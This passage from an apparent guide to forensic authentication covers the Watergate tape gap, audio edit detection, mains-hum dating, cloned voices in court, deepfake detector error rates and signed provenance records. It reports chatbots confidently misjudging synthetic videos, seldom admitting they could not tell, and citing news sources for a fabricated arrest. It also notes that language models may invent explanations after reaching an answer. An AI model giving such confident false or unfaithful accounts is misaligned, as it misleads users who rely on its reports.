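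The experts would not say that the erasure was deliberate. According to Time, their spokesman, Richard Bolt, conceded only that any accident must have been "repeated five times". They were right to stop there, because the marks show what someone did to the machine but not who did it or why. The Audio Engineering Society's *"Watergate" and Forensic Audio Engineering* calls the panel's report the textbook of the new field.

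### Objections to the panel

Geoff Shepard, who worked on Nixon's defence, attacks the investigation in The American Spectator's *The 18½ Minute Gap in Watergate Recording*. He says the panel sent the recorder to a hi-fi shop, where a technician threw away the faulty rectifier, so nobody could reproduce the buzz. Replacing the part helped to identify the source of the buzz, but if his account is accurate, discarding it was a serious mistake because an opposing expert could not repeat the test. Examiners should agree on any such change with both sides first and keep the part.

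Shepard also suggests an innocent cause. In 1974 a newspaper reported that a transcription service's altered Uher 5000s had been erasing tapes while rewinding. This fault could explain the gap only if it also left five pairs of start and stop marks, and Shepard offers no evidence that it does. His claim that Woods had her accident at Camp David in late September is also hard to accept. She was using a Sony recorder there, and Denny cites a purchase order showing that the Secret Service bought her the Uher on 1 October.

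The panel considered several alternative explanations in its final report of May 1974 and did not change its conclusions. A National Archives committee supported those conclusions in 2000, although it relied on the report and did not retest the tape. Attempts to recover the words have failed. The National Archives' *Archivist Accepts Watergate Tape Panel Recommendations* (2003) describes a trial in which participants tried to recover speech from erased test tapes. After seeing the results, the Archivist decided not to continue.

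The grand jury never indicted anyone for the erasure. The chain of custody was poor in the tape's first year, when the Secret Service had no procedure for lending tapes and an agent noted withdrawals on whatever was handy, including pieces of paper bag. The much better records for autumn 1973 show that Woods had the tape from 29 September to 13 November, but not who made the erasure.

### Finding cuts in a digital recording

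Examiners still want to know whether a recording is complete and continuous, as Acoustics Today puts it, but a digital file has no erase-head marks, so they have to look for breaks in the sound itself.

Examiners usually begin with a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. A fan or distant traffic appears as a steady band. If the band suddenly changes level or disappears between two words, someone may have cut the recording there. However, a phone's noise reduction can cause the same change by switching on and off between words, so the examiner should make test recordings with the same phone model and app.

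Reverberation is harder to fake by hand. A word may take two seconds to die away in a bare hall, but only a fraction of a second in a carpeted office. A word recorded in the office and inserted into a recording from the hall will fade too quickly, and a cut made right after a word may remove the end of its reverberation.

Compressing a sound recording leaves traces much like those in a JPEG. AAC, a common format for phone recordings, compresses sound in overlapping blocks that advance 1,024 samples at a time, or about 23 milliseconds at the usual sampling rate for music. If someone deletes part of a file and saves it again, the original blocks after the cut will normally be misaligned with those before it, since only one random cut in 1,024 would keep them aligned. If the second compression is much heavier than the first, it can hide the misalignment.

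An examiner also zooms in on the waveform to look for cuts. A crude cut joins two points with different values and makes a click, but most editing programs can remove the click by blending the two sides over a few milliseconds.

These checks are little use against speech that a model generated in one piece, because it contains no cut to find. Some programs can also replace a single word in the speaker's own voice and imitate the surrounding room sound. A real break may also have an innocent cause, since many recording apps let the user pause.

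### Dating a recording by its mains hum

The mains noise that helped the Watergate panel can also reveal when someone made a recording, through a technique called electrical network frequency (ENF) analysis. Power grids run at about 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, but the frequency rises slightly when generators supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less. These changes are nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid.

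Take the clip that Ben says he recorded at the warehouse on 3 May, and suppose the rival claim is that he recorded it in April. The examiner would:

1. Obtain a log of the grid's frequency for both months, with one value per second. Some grid operators keep one, and the Metropolitan Police in London began recording its own in the mid-2000s.
2. Filter the clip to leave only a narrow band around 50 hertz, or around a multiple such as 100 hertz if the hum is stronger there.
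3. Measure the hum's frequency in overlapping stretches of, say, ten seconds, moving forward one second each time. A stretch of that length only separates frequencies about 0.1 hertz apart, while the drift may be a few hundredths of a hertz. The program therefore fits a curve to the peak to locate its centre more exactly.
4. Slide the resulting series of values along the log and look for the best match.

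The choice of matching rule can change the answer. In this invented example, the figures are thousandths of a hertz above 50.

| | Four successive values | Mean squared difference from the clip | Correlation with the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's clip | 13, 21, 17, 9 | | |
| Log for 3 May | 8, 16, 12, 4 | 25 | 1.00 |
| Log for 9 April | 17, 16, 14, 13 | 16.5 | 0.42 |

April has the smaller squared difference, but May has the higher correlation, because the clip rises and falls exactly as the May log does. The constant gap of 5 could come from the phone's clock, since an error of only 0.01% shifts a 50-hertz hum by 0.005 hertz. In *Using the ENF Criterion for Determining the Time of Recording of Short Digital Audio Recordings*, Huijbregtse and Geradts (2009) recommended correlation as the more robust rule. They also warned that the method has inherent limits for recordings shorter than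 ten minutes.

Short recordings are more likely to be matched to the wrong date because a short series of values can resemble many parts of a log. Searching a whole year also creates 2,920 times as many opportunities for a false match as searching three hours of one evening. An examiner can measure the error rate for a particular case by making recordings of the same length, with similar hum, at known times and counting how often the program finds the wrong date.

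The hum can also expose a cut. At 50 hertz each cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, so deleting 3.005 seconds removes 150¼ cycles and makes the hum jump by a quarter of a cycle, or 90°. Deleting exactly 3 seconds removes 150 whole cycles and leaves no jump. If the examiner can see only jumps larger than 10°, about 6% of random cuts will escape detection. *Edit Detection in Speech Recordings via Instantaneous Electric Network Frequency Variations* (Esquef, Apolinário and Biscainho, 2014) describes a method that reduced the equal error rate for detecting edits from 7% to 4% on one collection of recordings. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a method misses edits as often as it wrongly reports them.

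Ben's phone runs on a battery, so no hum can reach it through a power cable. Its microphone may still pick up the sound of lights or a refrigerator, often at 100 hertz, but a recording made in a field may contain nothing usable. Compression can remove a weak hum, and ordinary telephone calls carry little below 300 hertz. The log also has to come from the right grid, because Texas, for instance, is on a separate grid from most of the United States.

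Even a good match shows only when the hum was recorded. If someone plays a cloned voice through a loudspeaker in the warehouse on 3 May, a phone recording of the playback will contain the correct hum for that day.

### The Kennedy recording

The field's best-known failure involved a Dallas police radio recording. *Reexamination of Acoustic Evidence in the Kennedy Assassination* (Committee on Ballistic Acoustics, 1982) explains that a microphone, presumably on a police motorcycle, had stuck open and was transmitting continuously at the time of the assassination. The House Select Committee on Assassinations, whose photographic panel had found no fakery in the Oswald pictures, also investigated this recording. It hired Bolt's firm, Bolt Beranek and Newman, and then Mark Weiss, who had also been on the Watergate panel, and his colleague Ernest Aschkenasy.

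Nobody can plainly hear shots on the recording, so the analysts looked for patterns of echoes. A gunshot reaches a microphone directly and then again after bouncing off buildings. An echo that travels 34 metres farther than the direct sound arrives about a tenth of a second later, so the delays depend on the positions of the gun and the microphone. The firm recorded test shots in Dallas, and Weiss and Aschkenasy calculated the delays for a gun on the grassy knoll, a slope ahead of the president's car. They concluded with 95% probability that a shot came from there, which would mean a second gunman. The House committee relied on this finding when it reported in 1979 that there had probably been a conspiracy.

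The 95% figure was misleading even before anyone checked the timing. It came from an estimate that random noise would match the predicted echoes that well at most 5% of the time. If a real shot would always match, that gives a likelihood ratio of 20. Someone who thought a knoll shot 10% likely on the other evidence should then have raised that to about 69%, not 95%. Weiss and Aschkenasy had also adjusted the assumed positions to improve the fit, which made a chance match more likely.

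The FBI published a sceptical review in November 1980. According to Koenig's *Acoustic Gunshot Analysis*, the review covered only the experts' reports and testimony, not the recordings themselves. The FBI also applied the experts' technique to a gunshot recorded in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1979, and it matched the supposed knoll shot. This false match showed that the technique could link a sound to the wrong city, though a single case can't establish an error rate.

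The decisive evidence was a few words of speech that Steve Barber, a drummer in Ohio, heard on a copy of the recording that came with a magazine. At the point where the shots were supposed to be, the Dallas sheriff, Bill Decker, could be heard faintly telling officers to "hold everything secure". He had said this on the other police channel after the shooting, and the open microphone had apparently picked it up from a nearby radio. The National Research Council's panel confirmed the match in 1982. The Sixth Floor Museum's *Acoustics Panel* summarizes the council panel's conclusion that the supposed gunshots were recorded about a minute after the assassination.

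In 2001 Donald Thomas challenged the panel in the journal *Science & Justice*. He lined up the two channels using a different overheard transmission, which put the sounds back at the time of the shooting, and calculated a 96.3% probability that they were gunshots. Four members of the panel and a colleague replied in the same journal in 2005. They reanalysed the recordings, rejected his timing and again placed the sounds about a minute after the shooting.

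The panel has the better argument. Decker's words are at the same place on the recording as the supposed shots, so the panel does not have to measure the time between different parts of the recording. Thomas's method requires that measurement, which is difficult because the second channel's recorder ran only when someone was speaking. For Thomas to be right, Decker's words must also have ended up in the wrong place on the recording, which is possible, perhaps because a needle jumped, but would need separate evidence.

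### How well people and software recognize cloned voices

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. Many services can make one from a short sample of the person's voice. In 2024 a recording appeared to capture Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, making racist and antisemitic remarks. The school system put him on leave and he received threats, according to EDRM's *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio*. He said from the start that the voice was not his, and in April the authorities announced that they believed he was right.

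People do badly at recognizing voices and at the separate task of recognizing fakes. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. In the 2026 study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, people who judged sound clips did no better than chance.

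Listeners mistook clones for the real speaker 80% of the time, so recognizing a voice is weak evidence of who spoke. Even if listeners always recognized the genuine speaker, the likelihood ratio in favour of the speaker over a clone would be only 1/0.8, or 1.25. A relative or close friend may do better than these listeners, who did not know the speakers, but clones are improving.

Software can detect the kinds of fakes it was trained on much better than people can, but it does much worse on other kinds. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, released in 2025, tested detectors on material that circulated online in 2024. Freely available audio detectors had an AUC 48% lower on this material than on older test collections. Commercial products did better, but not as well as forensic analysts.

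An examiner's own measurements can be just as hard to interpret. In *When Voices Lie*, Fernández and Flores Báez discuss a 76-second recording that became critical evidence in a Puerto Rico case in 2025. They found its pitch higher and more erratic than that of an authentic recording, and treated this as a hallmark of synthetic or manipulated audio. But the pitch of a person's voice also rises and becomes uneven when they are angry or frightened. To support their conclusion, they would need to compare the recording with genuine recordings of the speaker in a similar mood and with clones of the speaker's voice.

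### What a telephone does to the evidence

An ordinary telephone call carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz. This removes much of the hiss in an "s" and any flaws a voice model leaves at higher frequencies. A mobile phone also makes genuine speech look more synthetic. To save data, it encodes speech as numbers that describe the shape of the vocal tract and the sound passing through it, and the receiving phone rebuilds the voice from them. If part of the call is lost, the receiving phone may generate a few hundredths of a second of sound to fill the gap.

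ASVspoof 2021, a research competition, gives some idea of how transmission and compression affect detectors. The best entry had an equal error rate of 1.32% on speech sent through telephone systems, and the best on speech compressed in formats used for online media had 15.64%. At those error rates, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 75 in the telephone test and about 5 in the media test. The media test also used a wider variety of fakes, so compression does not account for the whole difference. The telephone result shows that detection can still work over a phone line, but the fakes came from generators from 2019 or earlier, so the 1.32% is a poor guide to the error rate on a call made with a current clone.

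To test a detector for use on a disputed call, an examiner could make 50 genuine and 50 cloned calls over the same network and run the detector on all of them. Even if it flags none of the genuine calls, its false positive rate might be as high as 6%, since a detector with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 50 genuine calls.

### Burnley v. Valentin

Courts often ask for much less. The federal case *Burnley v. Valentin*, decided in Virginia in March 2026, involved a settlement between neighbours. On 6 June 2024, a man calling himself Tyrone Jackson phoned the employer of Walburn, one of the neighbours, and accused Walburn of wrongdoing (Berman, 2026, *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake*). Walburn said the caller was Burnley, who would have broken the settlement by making the call. Burnley replied that it was either somebody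 else or an AI clone of his voice.

The employer had recorded the call in the ordinary course of business. Both Walburn and Walburn's supervisor swore that the court had an exact copy of the recording, and eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic, Rules Court, Rejecting Deepfake Claims* (2026) quotes Magistrate Judge Mark Colombell's finding that nobody had materially altered it. That finding did not settle who was speaking, because a caller can use a cloned voice during a live call, and the employer's system would record it accurately.

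Walburn identified the voice by ear. In a written declaration, he said he knew it from numerous conversations. At the hearing, he said there had been "two or three", four or five years earlier, and that he had sometimes heard Burnley outside. When Burnley asked how he had recognized the voice, Walburn answered "I have ears". He also said that the voice "sounds exactly like him". This testimony is some evidence against the suggestion that a stranger made the call in his own voice. But a good clone would also sound like Burnley, so the testimony is almost no evidence against the suggestion that someone cloned his voice.

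The court's decision was probably right, but Walburn's identification of the voice contributed little to it. The court had two better reasons. Burnley declined to testify under oath that the voice was not his, and he had contacted Walburn's previous employer in 2023 with nearly identical accusations. A forger would have needed a sample of Burnley's voice, knowledge of those accusations and a reason to frame him.

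In *United States v. Khalilian*, the defence objected that a threatening recording might be a deepfake, and the prosecution proposed to call someone who knew the defendant's voice. Mitchell, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, quotes the court's response: "That's probably enough to get it in." Experts who compare voices can face a much harder test than a neighbour, who can identify a voice from a few old conversations without using a tested method. In the George Zimmerman murder case in 2013, a Florida judge excluded some of these experts after a hearing.

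Phone company records would have been a better check in Burnley's case. A caller can falsify the number that the recipient sees, but can't easily falsify the log of outgoing calls kept by Burnley's phone company. The court could also have tested how well Walburn recognized Burnley's voice by playing him several unlabelled recordings over a telephone line, some of Burnley, some of men who sound like him and some of a clone. If Walburn had identified the clone as Burnley as confidently as he identified the real voice, his recognition of "Tyrone Jackson" could not have ruled out a clone.

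## Using software trained to detect AI-generated media

When a recording contains no cut, impossible shadow or mismatched hum, an examiner can still run it through a detector. A detector is software trained on examples to score how likely a recording is to be synthetic. Many companies offer detectors online, some for free, so a detector's score is often the first technical evidence anyone produces about a disputed picture or video.

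### How a detector is built

Developers generally work in these steps:

1. They collect thousands or millions of recordings and label each one genuine or synthetic. Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* stresses that a tool's accuracy depends on the quality, quantity and type of these examples.
2. A neural network converts each recording into a list of numbers, *x*₁ to *xₙ*, called features.
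3. The software multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant, giving a raw output *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *b*. Training adjusts the weights until synthetic examples tend to get a high *z* and genuine ones a low *z*.
4. It converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). A *z* of 0 becomes 50%, 1.8 becomes 86% and −3 becomes 5%.
5. The developer or user picks a threshold, often 50%, and the software flags everything above it.

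The network learns which features to use during training. Some generators build a small grid of numbers and enlarge it into a picture, which can leave a faint pattern that repeats every few pixels. *Don't Guess, Escalate* (Boato, Montibeller and colleagues, 2025) lists among the common traces unusual peaks in the frequency spectrum of a picture's noise, which people can't see.

The network may also pick up a difference that has nothing to do with AI. If all the genuine examples are JPEGs from phones and all the synthetic ones are uncompressed files, compression alone separates the two groups perfectly. The detector will then do very well in the developer's tests but flag genuine uncompressed pictures as synthetic. This danger is realistic. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, found clear differences in frequency patterns between genuine pictures from several research collections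 and genuine political pictures from social media. The research collections relied heavily on celebrity portraits and high-quality files, while most of the social media pictures were small and heavily compressed.

### Why accuracy falls on unfamiliar material

A new generator may leave different traces from those in a detector's training examples. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested three open detectors on 2,000 pictures that people posted on X in the week after OpenAI released GPT-Image-2, presenting them as that model's work. One detector, trained on pictures from 4,803 generators, caught only 7.5% of the posted pictures. It mostly scored them higher than genuine pictures, but nearly all the scores were below the standard threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many more, but finding the right one would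 have required labelled pictures from the new model. The other two detectors also predated GPT-Image-2, but they caught 79% and 85%.

Recompression removes fine detail, including many of the traces that detectors look for. When Lin and colleagues compressed, blurred and rotated their political pictures and videos, most detectors' AUC changed by less than 10%. This result is only partly reassuring, because the files came from social media and had probably already lost their most fragile traces.

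Partial edits are hard to detect because most of the recording is genuine. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that open video detectors were 31% less accurate on videos where only some faces were fake, and 17% less accurate when the manipulation affected something other than a face. Many detectors examine only faces, so they may miss a fabricated ballot box. A tool may also detect only one kind of fake. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, shows a screenshot of a face-swapped Vladimir Putin that a detector of fully generated images rated as probably real.

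There is less evidence about unfamiliar faces. Chandra and colleagues found no significant effect of skin colour on the accuracy of image detectors, but those detectors did little better than guessing for any skin colour, which would hide a difference. Voice detectors were about 7% less accurate on speech in languages other than English.

### Tests on pictures and videos from real circulation

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* tested detectors on 1,975 pictures and 45 hours of video that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Open detectors that had scored nearly perfectly on older collections did badly. One image detector's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Chandra and colleagues report an average fall of 45% for image detectors and 50% for video detectors, although the video figures in their table work out at about 41%. The collection probably contains more hard cases than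 ordinary social media does, since users tended to submit what they couldn't judge. An examiner's cases are likely to be hard for the same reason.

The best commercial products did much better, but none reached 90% accuracy. Chandra and colleagues believe human analysts would, because their own labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items. That is a weak argument, since people who use the same checklist can agree and still be wrong. The commercial lead may have been temporary. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that simple open detectors have since come close on the same material.

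*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports a larger test on about 21,700 pictures that X users had marked as misleading between 2023 and 2025. Half were AI-generated and half were genuine pictures with false captions. Three open detectors caught between 41% and 53% of the synthetic pictures and wrongly flagged between 25% and 31% of the genuine ones. One of them, RINE, caught 75% of the synthetic pictures from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, while its false alarm rate stayed roughly level. The labels came partly from software, but a manual check agreed with 91% of those for AI-generated pictures, so labelling errors can't explain why the detectors missed about half of the synthetic pictures.

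In September 2025, Lin and colleagues tested commercial tools on 232 political pictures and 173 political videos. Reality Defender classified 93.5% of the pictures correctly. Labelling every video fake would have been right 81.5% of the time, because 141 of the 173 were fake, and all three commercial tools that could handle video were less accurate than that. Accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of real and fake items, so the table gives results for each separately.

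| Test | Detector | Synthetic items caught | Genuine items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues, pictures | Commercial product with the highest AUC | 71% | about 1% |
| Chandra and colleagues, videos | Best commercial product | 77% | about 21% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues, pictures | BFree (open) | 53% | 28% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues, pictures | GPT-5-mini (chatbot model) | 55% | 15% |
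| Lin and colleagues, pictures | Reality Defender | 94% | 4 of 32 |
| Lin and colleagues, videos | AI or Not | 83% | 19 of 32 |
| Lin and colleagues, videos | Hive | 34% | 3 of 32 |
| Ali, GPT-Image-2 pictures | Hive | 84% | 0 of 200 |

(Some figures follow from the accuracy and other rates that the studies report.)

The two rows for Hive show how poorly a result transfers from one kind of material to another. Ali's genuine pictures came from Flickr and dated from 2004 to 2014, before phones began to process pictures heavily, so the absence of false alarms may not hold for a photograph taken this year. Lin and colleagues had only 32 genuine items of each kind, so Reality Defender's actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 29%.

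For *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), *The New York Times* ran more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. The tools generally did better on genuine images than on fakes, and few could analyse video. The White House had altered and posted a photograph of an arrested woman, and most of the detectors classified it as real.

### Asking a chatbot

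Many people ask a chatbot whether a video is real. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested this for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They made 20 videos of false news with OpenAI's generator Sora, removed the visible watermarks with a free tool, and asked each chatbot "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about every video. Grok failed to identify the videos as synthetic in 95% of its 40 answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. Refusals counted as failures, but the chatbots seldom said that they lacked the ability to identify synthetic videos. ChatGPT and Gemini both said that news sources supported a fabricated arrest of a six-year-old.

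Lin and colleagues got a much better result from GPT-5, with an AUC of 0.97 on political pictures and 0.85 on videos. They suggest that paid chatbots benefit from searching the web, where fact-checkers may already have exposed a well-known fake. Searching helps less with a brand-new video, like those in the NewsGuard test. All three companies have released newer models since January 2026, so the exact failure rates are out of date. But an examiner who uses a chatbot should find out whether its answer came from the pixels or from an article it found online.

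### How many flags are right

Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 clips from the public, of which 2% are synthetic, and its detector catches 90% of the synthetic clips and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones. It flags 180 synthetic clips and 980 genuine ones, so only about 16% of its 1,160 flags are right.

A journalist who called every flagged clip a fake would be wrong about five times out of six. Multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the same answer. The odds that a clip is fake are 2 to 98 before the test, and the ratio is 90/10 = 9, so the odds that a flagged clip is fake are 18 to 98.

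The base rate is rarely known. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, Hany Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, but "fake" may include much that AI did not make. Chrysidis and colleagues found that, of about 66,000 posts with pictures that X users had marked as misleading, 16.3% involved AI-generated pictures and 60.2% involved genuine pictures with misleading captions. The next table shows what share of flags would be right at different base rates, using the error rates they measured for two of the detectors they tested.

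| Base rate | Newspaper's detector (90% caught, 10% false alarms) | GPT-5-mini | BFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 7% | 4% |
| 16.3% | 64% | 42% | 27% |
| 50% | 90% | 79% | 65% |

### What "86% fake" means

The "86% fake" that a user sees on a screen is the detector's raw output after the conversion described above. Users will naturally read it as the probability that the picture is fake, but it can differ from that probability for two separate reasons.

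A detector's score may not match the actual probability that an item is synthetic. A score of 86% is calibrated if 86% of the items that receive it are synthetic. Training often makes neural networks overconfident. To check calibration, an examiner could run the detector on 1,000 synthetic and 1,000 genuine pictures and look only at those that score between 84% and 88%. If 60 of these are synthetic and 20 are genuine, a picture in this collection that scores about 86% has a 75% chance of being synthetic.

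The examiner's cases may also have a different base rate from the collection, which was half synthetic. This score was three times as common among the synthetic pictures as among the genuine ones (60 in 1,000 against 20 in 1,000), so the likelihood ratio is 3. If only 2% of incoming pictures are synthetic, a picture with this score has about a 6% probability of being synthetic.

Boato and colleagues mention temperature scaling, a common way to correct the scale. The developer divides every *z* by the same number, chosen on labelled examples. Dividing by about 1.65 turns an 86% into a 75%. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUC stays the same. But the correction depends on the examples, and one that worked on last year's generators may be wrong for this year's. Lin and colleagues raise the more basic objection that people use a detector because they don't know which items are fake,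 so they usually lack the labelled material that calibration requires.

### Genuine recordings flagged as fake

In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, rumours spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Grok had already told users that an image of him showed six fingers, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. Netanyahu then posted a video of himself drinking coffee in a café. Users on X ran it through Hive's detector, which gave a 96.9% probability that it was AI-generated, and shared the result as proof that he was dead.

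The video was genuine. PolitiFact matched the beams and shelves behind him to a video of the same café from September 2025. GetReal Security, a company Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI in the picture or the sound, although two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results from their own analysis. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez suggest in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (2026) that a filter or light edit blurred the background and caused the high score. This is plausible, but Hive did not respond to their questions.

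The false alarm did lasting damage. According to BOOM, each new video meant to show that Netanyahu was alive met fresh claims of fakery. An AI-written entry on a monitoring site run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, listed the café video as a suspected deepfake (*Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns*, 2026).

False alarms can also harm victims, because anyone who wants to deny an atrocity can cite them. DIYPhotography's *This Is Why We Still Can’t Trust AI Image Detectors 100%* summarizes a *Guardian* report that AI tools wrongly labeled photographs of graves in Minab, Iran, as fake. Investigators later confirmed that the pictures were real.

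Blachez and colleagues, also at NewsGuard, then tested five detectors on 15 genuine news pictures from the war. Ten of the 75 checks (13%) produced false alarms, six of them from ScamAI and none from Hive or Sightengine. The testers also used AI to change the meaning of the same pictures, for example by adding smoke over a nuclear site. Sightengine detected only five of the 15 altered pictures, while AI or Not detected all 15. AI or Not had one false alarm on the 15 genuine pictures, compared with 19 on 32 genuine political videos.

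They also asked AI tools to improve the lighting and blur the background without changing what the pictures showed. Individual detectors flagged between 27% and 93% of these pictures as AI-generated. Neither figure is clearly wrong, because AI had processed the pictures. The companies have not agreed on what their products should detect, and many users will take "AI-generated" to mean that the pictured event never happened. An examiner should therefore find out whether a flag means that AI made the scene, changed part of it, or only improved the lighting.

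### What detectors are good for

Speed is the strongest argument for detectors. In the newspaper example, staff who examined only the 1,160 flagged clips would find 180 of the 200 synthetic ones and miss 20, while looking at less than an eighth of the material. Only about 16% of the flagged clips would be synthetic, but that is acceptable when a flag leads only to a closer look. Detectors can also pick up statistical traces that no person could see, which becomes more valuable as visible mistakes disappear from synthetic media.

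Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues compared public tools with the judgment of a professional investigator. The AI classifiers rarely flagged a genuine image but missed many fakes, including every sampled image from HeyGen, a service that makes synthetic presenters. The investigator was more accurate than any classifier on the same images. In most disagreements, the investigator had correctly identified a fake that a classifier classified as real. Rettinger and colleagues recommend the tools for early sorting but not as evidence on their own.

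Using several detectors together can reduce false alarms. Ali ran four on 200 synthetic and 200 genuine pictures. Counting a picture as synthetic if any one detector flagged it caught 98% of the synthetic pictures but also flagged 28% of the genuine ones. Requiring two detectors to agree lowered these figures to 89% and 2%. Much of the drop in false alarms comes from starting with a very permissive rule, since Hive, one of the four, caught 84% on its own without a false alarm. Ali did not test whether a stricter threshold on a single detector would work as well.

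An examiner should not multiply the error rates of detectors that agree, because detectors trained on similar examples can make similar mistakes. Two of the open detectors wrongly flagged 16.8% and 5.5% of Ali's full set of 2,000 genuine pictures. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have had about 18 flagged pictures in common, but they had at least 32.

### Conditions for using a score in a report

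An examiner who wants to rely on a detector's output, in a report or later as evidence in court, needs to meet several conditions:

1. **Validate on similar material.** *AIGI-26* (2026) offers 126,600 pictures from 26 recent generators and as many real ones, which is a useful start. If the disputed picture came through a messaging service, the test pictures should go through it too. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, the examiner would need about 3,000 genuine pictures without a single false alarm.
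2. **Fix the version.** Online services can change without notice. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images posted by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. The report should record the version, settings and date, and the examiner should repeat the validation after any update.
3. **State both error rates.** They should apply to the threshold used in the case, and the examiner should choose that threshold before running the disputed file.
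4. **Allow no answer.** The examiner can set a range of middling scores in which the detector reports nothing, and should state how often that happened during validation. A tool that makes few errors because it answers only the easy cases may be of little help with a hard one.

Conformal prediction, which Boato and colleagues recommend, is one way to decide when the evidence is too weak. In a simple version, the examiner runs the detector on 199 genuine pictures similar to the disputed one and counts how many score at least as high as it does. If three do, the result is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 2%. An examiner who flags a picture only when this figure is 5% or less will wrongly flag at most 5% of genuine pictures in the long run. This guarantee holds even if the detector is bad, though a bad detector will leave most fakes unflagged. It does require that the disputed picture, if genuine, be a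 typical member of the same population as the 199.

### Forensic agents

Boato and colleagues propose putting an AI agent in charge of the tools. The agent would first examine the file's metadata, format and compression history and search for other copies online. It would then choose suitable tests, such as a shadow analysis for a street scene or a sensor fingerprint if a phone is available, and weigh each result by how reliable the test is on that kind of file. Its report would give a calibrated level of confidence and list every model, version and setting. If the evidence was weak or contradictory, the agent would leave the decision to a person.

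Careful examiners already do much of this, and an agent could do it for many more files. But the article is a proposal with no test results, and three of its five authors are founders or executives of Truebees, a forensics company. The agent's explanations may also be unreliable. Boato and colleagues want a language model to set out its reasoning step by step, but Ali cites research showing that such models often arrive at an answer first and then construct an argument for it. An examiner could test for this by removing the evidence the agent cites and running the case again. If the conclusion and confidence stay the same, the explanation probably doesn't give the real reason for the answer.

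## Checking signed provenance records and watermarks

Detectors look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, but some cameras and generators now also mark their files deliberately. They attach a signed statement of the file's origin and edits, called a provenance record, or hide a watermark in the picture or sound. Checking either takes seconds, but it is easy to overstate what the result shows.

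### How a provenance record works

Most provenance records follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a project of more than 300 organizations and individuals. Companies often call the records Content Credentials. Using the parts that C2PA (2025) describes, a picture from Ben's phone would go through these steps:

1. The camera app hashes the picture.
2. It writes a set of statements. Two are compulsory: the hash, and a list of actions such as "created" or "edited". Others may give the camera model, time or place.
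3. It combines the statements into a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that the phone keeps in protected hardware. It adds a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms who holds the key.
4. If the phone is online, it can ask a timestamp authority to sign the current time together with a hash of the record.
5. Later, a verifier hashes the picture again, compares the result with the stored hash, checks the signature, and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's list of trusted issuers.

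RSA, one of the signature methods that the standard allows, shows how step 5 can work without the private key. Suppose the public key is 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the claim's hash is 5. The signer calculates 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. The verifier calculates 14³ = 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. If someone changes the claim so that its hash is 6, the signature still gives 5 and the check fails. A forger could work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. In a real key, the number in place of 33 has more than 600 digits, and no published method can factor it in a practical time.

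An editing program that supports the standard adds a new record, which describes the edit and includes the old record as an "ingredient". A program that doesn't support it may leave the old record attached, even though it no longer matches the file. That mismatch shows the file has changed, but the change may be harmless.

### What a valid record establishes

A valid record shows that someone with access to a particular key signed these statements about exactly this file. C2PA states that its records provide no judgment about whether the statements are "true". A signer can lie, and a camera that hasn't been tampered with will still sign a photograph of a screen. Sony partly addresses the second problem with technology that, according to its *Camera Authenticity Solution*, can verify that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a flat display.

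The date and time in the statements may come from the phone's own clock, which Ben can change. A trusted timestamp is better, but it shows only that the file existed by a certain moment. If Ben took the picture in April, kept the phone offline and connected it on 3 May, a timestamp of 3 May would still be genuine.

Apple (2026) has closed this gap in Apple Reference Image, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that does not use C2PA. The phone collects a signed time token from Apple every 15 minutes on average and includes the most recent one in the signed picture. Since the phone could not have had the token before Apple issued it, the picture must be more recent than the token. A second token, collected after the shot, gives the latest possible time. If the phone has been offline for a week, the two tokens may be a week apart.

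### The Nikon Z6III failure

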